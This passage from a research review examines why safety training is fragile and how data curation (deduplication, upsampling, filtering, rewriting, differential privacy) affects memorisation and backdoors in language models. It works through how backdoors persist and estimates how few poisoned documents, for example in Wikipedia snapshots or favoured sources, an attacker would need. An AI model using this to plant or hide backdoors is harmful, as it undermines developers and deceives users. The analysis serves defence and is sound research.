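Safety learned from documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it for a few epochs on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the lowest price over the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model described and endorsed the charter as before.

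Evidence from commercial laboratories is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that training on documents about a written set of principles improved behaviour in new situations, and that the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. But researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

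One proposed reason that later safety training is fragile is that pretraining uses far more data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the "elasticity" account of Ji and colleagues, in which the larger pretraining corpus pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites the same line of work for the finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviours but not those learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues looked for this pull during their harmless fine-tuning and did not find it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted by fine-tuning often survived safety training.

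### Do backdoors have an advantage?

A backdoor could last longer than a refusal for two reasons. Nearly every ordinary example rewards the model for complying, but few directly contradict a backdoor. A backdoor also depends on one narrow cue, while refusing requires the model to recognize harmful requests in many forms.

Qi and colleagues' experiments support the first reason. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, GPT-3.5 gave maximally harmful answers to 91.8% of test requests. Adding 100 refusals to the data reduced this to 23.0%. In another run, the 100 compliant examples contained a trigger and the 100 refusals did not. The model then gave maximally harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and only 4.2% of those without it. The trigger allowed the model to learn both behaviours with much less conflict. However, GPT-3.5 already refused most harmful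 requests before fine-tuning, which gave the refusals an advantage.

Backdoors lose this protection when later data resembles the inputs that activate them, as it did for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for refusals. Its experiments used safety datasets of 1,000 to 7,700 examples, followed by fine-tuning on other data, and refusals lasted longer when the two datasets were less alike. Whether a behaviour lasts therefore seems to depend more on whether later data conflicts with it than on whether it is harmful.

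Part of the apparent difference also comes from how success is judged. After about 2,800 updates without replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model still did not comply with two thirds of harmful requests, down from 94%. By the measure used for backdoors, its refusals survived better than the basic backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' agents, which worked on at most 20% of inputs after about as many clean updates. But a developer would consider complying with a third of harmful requests a serious failure, while an attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works two thirds of the time. The comparison is rough, because Llama's original safety training probably used many more than a few hundred examples, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only a small set of added parameters.

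The evidence for the second reason, that narrow behaviours are easier to learn and retain, is weaker. Bianchi and colleagues found that refusals did not transfer fully even between phrasings. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed those five almost perfectly but followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% without the charter documents.

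The same researchers ran a reverse test that is close to a fair comparison. They trained a model on documents about maximizing profit, then fine-tuned it on 164 examples that favoured the charter. Its preference for the lowest price fell by 46 points, from 92% to 46%, compared with a 77-point fall in the opposite direction. This may be because "choose the cheapest" is easier to learn from a few examples than a list of rules. But the models may also have favoured low prices from the start, and most conditions had only one run.

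However, models can sometimes learn broad behaviours from few examples. Souly and colleagues backdoored Llama to comply with varied harmful requests using only about 30 poisoned examples. The model presumably already knew how to comply and only had to learn when to do so. A few refusals could work the same way in a model that already recognizes harmful requests, which would explain why replaying 500 examples had such a strong effect. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested what the examples changed inside the model.

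No study discussed here varies the number of safety examples and the number of epochs independently and then measures what the model retains after further training. Bianchi and colleagues changed only the number of examples, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept both fixed, so it is unclear whether 50 refusals repeated for eight epochs are retained as well as 400 different ones seen once.

A direct comparison with backdoors would have to start from a model with no safety training. Researchers could teach it refusals and a harmless backdoor, using the same number of examples and epochs for each, then continue with ordinary fine-tuning. They would need to add fine-tuning data that contradicts the backdoor as often as the ordinary data contradicts refusal, and to track the probabilities of both responses as well as the success rates.

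## What can data curation do?

Before training starts, developers can influence what a model will memorize by removing duplicates, choosing how often to sample each source, and filtering or rewriting documents. Most of these measures act on particular wordings, so they do more to protect private or copyrighted text than to prevent backdoors, which a model can learn from many differently worded documents.

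### Removing duplicates

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a web dataset whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates. Lee and colleagues used two methods to find the remaining duplicates.

Exact matching finds passages that recur word for word. It joins all the documents into one long sequence, lists the text that starts at each position, and sorts the list alphabetically. This puts copies of a passage next to each other, so one scan finds them all. Whenever two documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens, the researchers removed the shared passage from one of them, which eliminated 7.2% of C4's tokens.

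Near-duplicate matching finds whole documents that differ only in details, such as flight adverts with different city names. The program breaks each document into runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so a technique called MinHash gives each document a numerical signature and picks out pairs whose signatures partly match. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance of picking out a pair is

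1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450

The deduplication program has a 99.5% chance of flagging a pair of documents as a possible match if their similarity is 0.8, 30% if it is 0.7 and 0.04% if it is 0.5. It then runs a slower check on the flagged pairs and groups the matching documents so that the developer can keep one from each group. About 3% of C4's documents were near-duplicates.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of C4 and had them write 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data.

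| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication shortened training without making the models worse overall at predicting new text. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained without repeated passages reproduced about 20 times less training text than the original model.

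Training for more epochs reverses some of the benefit of deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the epochs for a smaller model roughly tripled how often it generated training sequences, regardless of how many copies each had. If their results follow a power law, doubling the number of copies would increase this rate about eightfold. This suggests that an extra copy strengthens memorization more than an extra epoch, although heavily copied texts also differ in content. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that deduplication reduced memorization only slightly in the Pythia models, possibly because the deduplicated versions trained for 1.5 epochs.

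Developers now remove much more. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute's newer open models, describes removing duplicates from 38.7 billion web pages in three steps. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion pages, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, about a quarter of the original number. The last step cut repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

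Even this process can leave repeated passages. The developers split the pages into 57 parts for the last step and searched each part separately, so a passage could survive once in every part.

### What deduplication misses

Small changes to a text can hide it from these methods without doing much to prevent memorization. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) trained four models on 100-token canaries and altered versions of them, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. Across the four models, a version with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

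Lee and colleagues' settings would almost never catch the version with 10% of its tokens replaced. If the replacements are scattered at random, about 59% of the five-token runs stay intact (0.9^5), which gives a similarity of 0.42 and a chance of about 1 in 80,000 of detecting the pair. The version would also rarely contain 50 unchanged tokens in a row.

Such near-copies are common. In a web dataset already deduplicated at the document level, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 versions with about 10% of the text changed. If each of these versions has at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, together they have the effect of at least 1,800 exact copies, so removing only the exact copies would leave more than half of the total effect.

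Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2022 that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of data will miss some duplicates. Even perfect deduplication would not stop all recitation. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of text that a model completed after strict filtering, including a list of consecutive dates and the alphabet. A model can continue these sequences without having memorized the page they came from. This may also partly explain why Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model completed most sequences whose exact copies they had removed, since they tested only 25 tokens of each.

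Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depended mainly on shared wording. Replacement words that preserved the meaning of a canary strengthened memorization only slightly more than words that did not. Deduplication therefore targets the main cause of verbatim memorization, even if it misses many cases.

A backdoor instead depends on a rule that the poisoned documents share. If an attacker plants 250 copies of one document, deduplication leaves a single copy. But 250 documents with different text may have only a short trigger and a type of response in common, which is too little for either method to match. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would probably get through deduplication for this reason.

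Deduplication doesn't remove knowledge that appears in only one document, but it can weaken knowledge that a model would have learned from repetition. Lee and colleagues note that some tasks require memorization, such as answering factual questions without a reference text. They also warn that author credits often recur across documents, so removing repeated passages could delete the credit and leave the content. A developer who wants a model to train repeatedly on a few safety documents has to add the repeats after deduplication.

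### Sampling trusted sources more often

After removing accidental repetition, developers often repeat some data deliberately. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), OpenAI sampled the high-quality parts of GPT-3's training data more heavily. The Olmo 3 developers scored web pages for quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In one example, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and included each page in the top 5% seven times.

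This also multiplies the model's exposures to anything an attacker has planted in the favoured source. The expected number of exposures per epoch is the number of planted documents that survive deduplication and filtering, multiplied by the sampling factor. The table gives this number for the sources in *Olmo 3*, assuming that 250 planted documents survive in each source and that the developers sample evenly within it.

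| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Sampling factor | Exposures from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 1,114 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 746 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 | 593 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | 207 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 | 170 |
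| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 | 139 |

The number of repetitions varies widely around the average for general web pages. If the scores of all 250 planted pages placed them in a group that the developers repeated seven times, they would produce 1,750 exposures. An attacker could then reach 250 exposures with 36 different pages, although repeated pages may not work as well as different ones.

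The same repetition can help a model learn wanted behaviours. A developer can sample a small collection of safety documents more heavily, provided they are varied enough that the model doesn't simply memorize them. For private or copyrighted text, heavier sampling undoes part of the benefit of deduplication, since a page that appears once in the dataset can get seven exposures. The model also sees less rare knowledge from outside the heavily sampled sources, because in a run of fixed length each repeat takes the place of another page.

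### How much could an attacker alter?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get material into a training set. Some image datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images later. Some of the domains had expired, and the researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

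They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers use for training. A harmful edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after volunteers correct the live page. The researchers estimated from past edits and corrections that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the documents in an English Wikipedia snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

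The 6.5% estimate is a share of articles, though it is sometimes treated as a share of tokens. The two shares are equal only if the altered articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all their text. Olmo 3's pool contained 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so altering 6.5% of them would affect about 434,000 documents. These would make up only about 0.003% of the tokens in the final training data, because Wikipedia was a very small part of it.

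If a few hundred documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker would need far less than 6.5%. At the sampling factor of 0.68, about 370 altered documents would give 250 exposures. If the developers had sampled Wikipedia four times, 63 would have been enough. The limits on editing that make 6.5% unrealistic might not prevent changes on this scale.

Carlini and colleagues recommended defences that don't depend on recognizing poisoned text. A dataset's publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if the content does, so that users can reject altered files. The publishers of six of the ten datasets the researchers examined adopted these checks. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or wait before including new edits so that volunteers have time to correct them.

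Such defences remove little rare knowledge, though hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized images, and a delay keeps out some recent information. They don't protect against poison that was already present when the publisher collected the data, and they do nothing about private text.

### Filtering documents

Filtering can remove private text that deduplication misses because the text appears only once. For its academic PDFs, the Olmo 3 team used language models to find documents that contained sensitive personal information, such as identity numbers, or connected private details to a named person. The rules depended on the type of document, so a conference paper that listed its authors' names and employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same details could not. This step removed 4.9% of the documents.

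In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole topic. They removed text about biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched for listed terms. A small classifier could then judge the documents with at least two matches, but the strictest version removed all of them, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

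The filtered models scored at about chance on a test of related but harmless knowledge in which they rated each answer separately, and they showed no measurable loss of general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 updates of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the topic, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly restored knowledge that another method had suppressed after pretraining. Keeping information out of the training data therefore seems much more durable than suppressing it later.

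The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering also seems to work less well for general tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on such knowledge. Removing all harmful text could make a model worse at refusing harmful requests because it would be less able to recognize them.

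Like precise knowledge, a backdoor may depend on a few hundred documents, but the developer usually doesn't know what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues did not test backdoors. A filter that caught 90% of 250 poisoned documents would still leave 25, and an attacker could get 250 past it by planting 2,500. If the filter also wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would discard 9.7 million clean documents from a collection the size of Olmo 3's.

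Filtering loses rare knowledge mainly by removing documents it should have kept. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that standard benchmarks may miss the effects. A subject that appears in only a few documents could disappear if those documents use terms on the filter's list. The researchers also had to train the filtered models for slightly more than one epoch to reach the same number of tokens, so the remaining data was repeated a little more.

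### Rewriting documents

Developers can rewrite training data without having to decide which documents are poisoned. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training. For each example, a program retrieved similar ones from a harmless dataset to guide the rewrite.

They tested this on five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting with the retrieved examples reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, while rewriting without them reduced it to 40.2%. With retrieval, the rate ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% across models, so rewriting weakened the backdoors but didn't reliably prevent them.

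Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that retrieving harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The theorem doesn't give the size of this increase, and a few documents that keep the trigger and response after rewriting could still be enough to implant a backdoor. In one test, rewriting increased the total time for training and evaluation by 38.5%. Rewriting a pretraining dataset would mean generating trillions of tokens.

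Rewriting copyrighted text should reduce recitation of the original because it changes the wording, although Halloran and Bhatt did not test this. Rewriting protects private facts less, because the Hubble models also learned personal details from paraphrased biographies. A rewriter would have to remove those details as well as change the sentences.

Rewriting could also damage rare behaviours that developers want. A refusal example needs a harmful request, so a rewriter that makes the request harmless removes the reason to refuse. Developers may therefore need to exempt safety examples from rewriting. Halloran and Bhatt found no loss on general language tasks, but these tests would not show whether the rewriter had dropped an unusual name or replaced a rare fact with a more familiar one.

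### When the response is not in the data

Filters and human reviewers look for suspicious content, but a model can learn a response that no training document contains. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. The models learned to give secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the data. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks did not fall.

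The researchers designed the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. A statistical test could detect the secret with less than a 1 in 10^55 chance of a false alarm, but running the test requires knowing the owner's secret. A developer who searched the documents for a harmful response would find nothing.

Inspecting fine-tuning data can also fail to reveal what it will teach a model. Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no German, but they taught a model to answer in German. Inspection can still catch openly poisoned examples, but finding no suspicious response doesn't establish that the data is safe. Checking where documents came from, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, is therefore useful even when a developer can read them.

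### Limiting the influence of each example

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that models memorize some text even when the training data contains little or no duplication. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much each example can influence the model. It is a property of the training method rather than the data, but its protection depends heavily on how many copies of an example the data contains.

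Let *M*(*D*) be the model that results from training on a dataset *D*. The method is differentially private if, for any dataset *D′* that differs from *D* in one example, and any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and *δ* allows a tiny chance of failure. Developers usually meet this condition by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update.

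Suppose a model would have a one-in-a-million probability of reciting a particular person's ID number if the number were not in its training data. With *ε* = 1 and a negligible *δ*, training on one document that contains the number can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million.

If the two datasets differ in *k* examples, the bound applies once for each change, and the factors multiply:

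Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^(*kε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + *δ* × (e^(*kε*) − 1)/(e^*ε* − 1)

With ten copies of the ID number, the limit rises from 2.7 in a million to 2.2%. With 14 copies it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything, though the noise may still prevent memorization in practice.

The value of *ε* accounts for every update in the run, so the guarantee for one example covers its repetition across epochs, but not extra copies of it in the dataset. The developer generally has to add more noise to keep the same *ε* over more epochs. Removing duplicates before training makes the guarantee more useful, but it doesn't help with a private fact that appears in many differently worded documents.

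The guarantee is even weaker against backdoors. Limiting the effect of 250 poisoned documents to a factor of ten would require an *ε* of about 0.009, and therefore far more noise than *ε* = 1.

Differential privacy also limits what a model can learn from rare documents. If a model has a 0.1% chance of guessing an obscure fact, training on the only document that states it can raise the chance to at most 0.27% when *ε* = 1. Feldman argued that a learner must memorize such facts to do well on rare cases. A few hundred safety examples can still have a combined effect, because the bound loosens as their number grows. But the noise that differential privacy adds during training would probably make them harder to learn from.

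### Diluting sensitive text or placing it early

The experiments on dilution and timing suggest two other measures for text that a developer wants to use but not reproduce, such as licensed books. The developer can train on more text from other sources, or place the sensitive text early in training so that the model has time to forget its wording. If the developer can identify private text that the model doesn't need, deleting it is safer than relying on either measure.

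Dilution works best for passages with few copies, and only if the corpus grows faster than the model. It is a poor defence against backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to implant one. Collecting more web text could even help an attacker, because if poisoned pages make up a constant share of the web, a corpus twice as large contains twice as many of them.

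Early placement is more promising against backdoors, because they can fade during later clean training. A developer doesn't know which documents are poisoned, but could train on the least trusted sources first. However, Hu and colleagues' backdoors still worked after full post-training, so the developer would also need to check the data.

Both measures weaken the model's memory of useful rare facts, just as they weaken its memory of sensitive text. It is better to place the facts that the model should keep, along with safety examples, late in training or to replay them then. The late stages therefore need the most trustworthy data, but current practice doesn't restrict them to sources that the developer controls. In Olmo 3's mid-training, web pages selected for quality supplied 22.4 billion of the 100 billion tokens. A poisoned page that scored well for quality could appear several times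 in pretraining and then again near the end, when little training is left in which the model could forget it.
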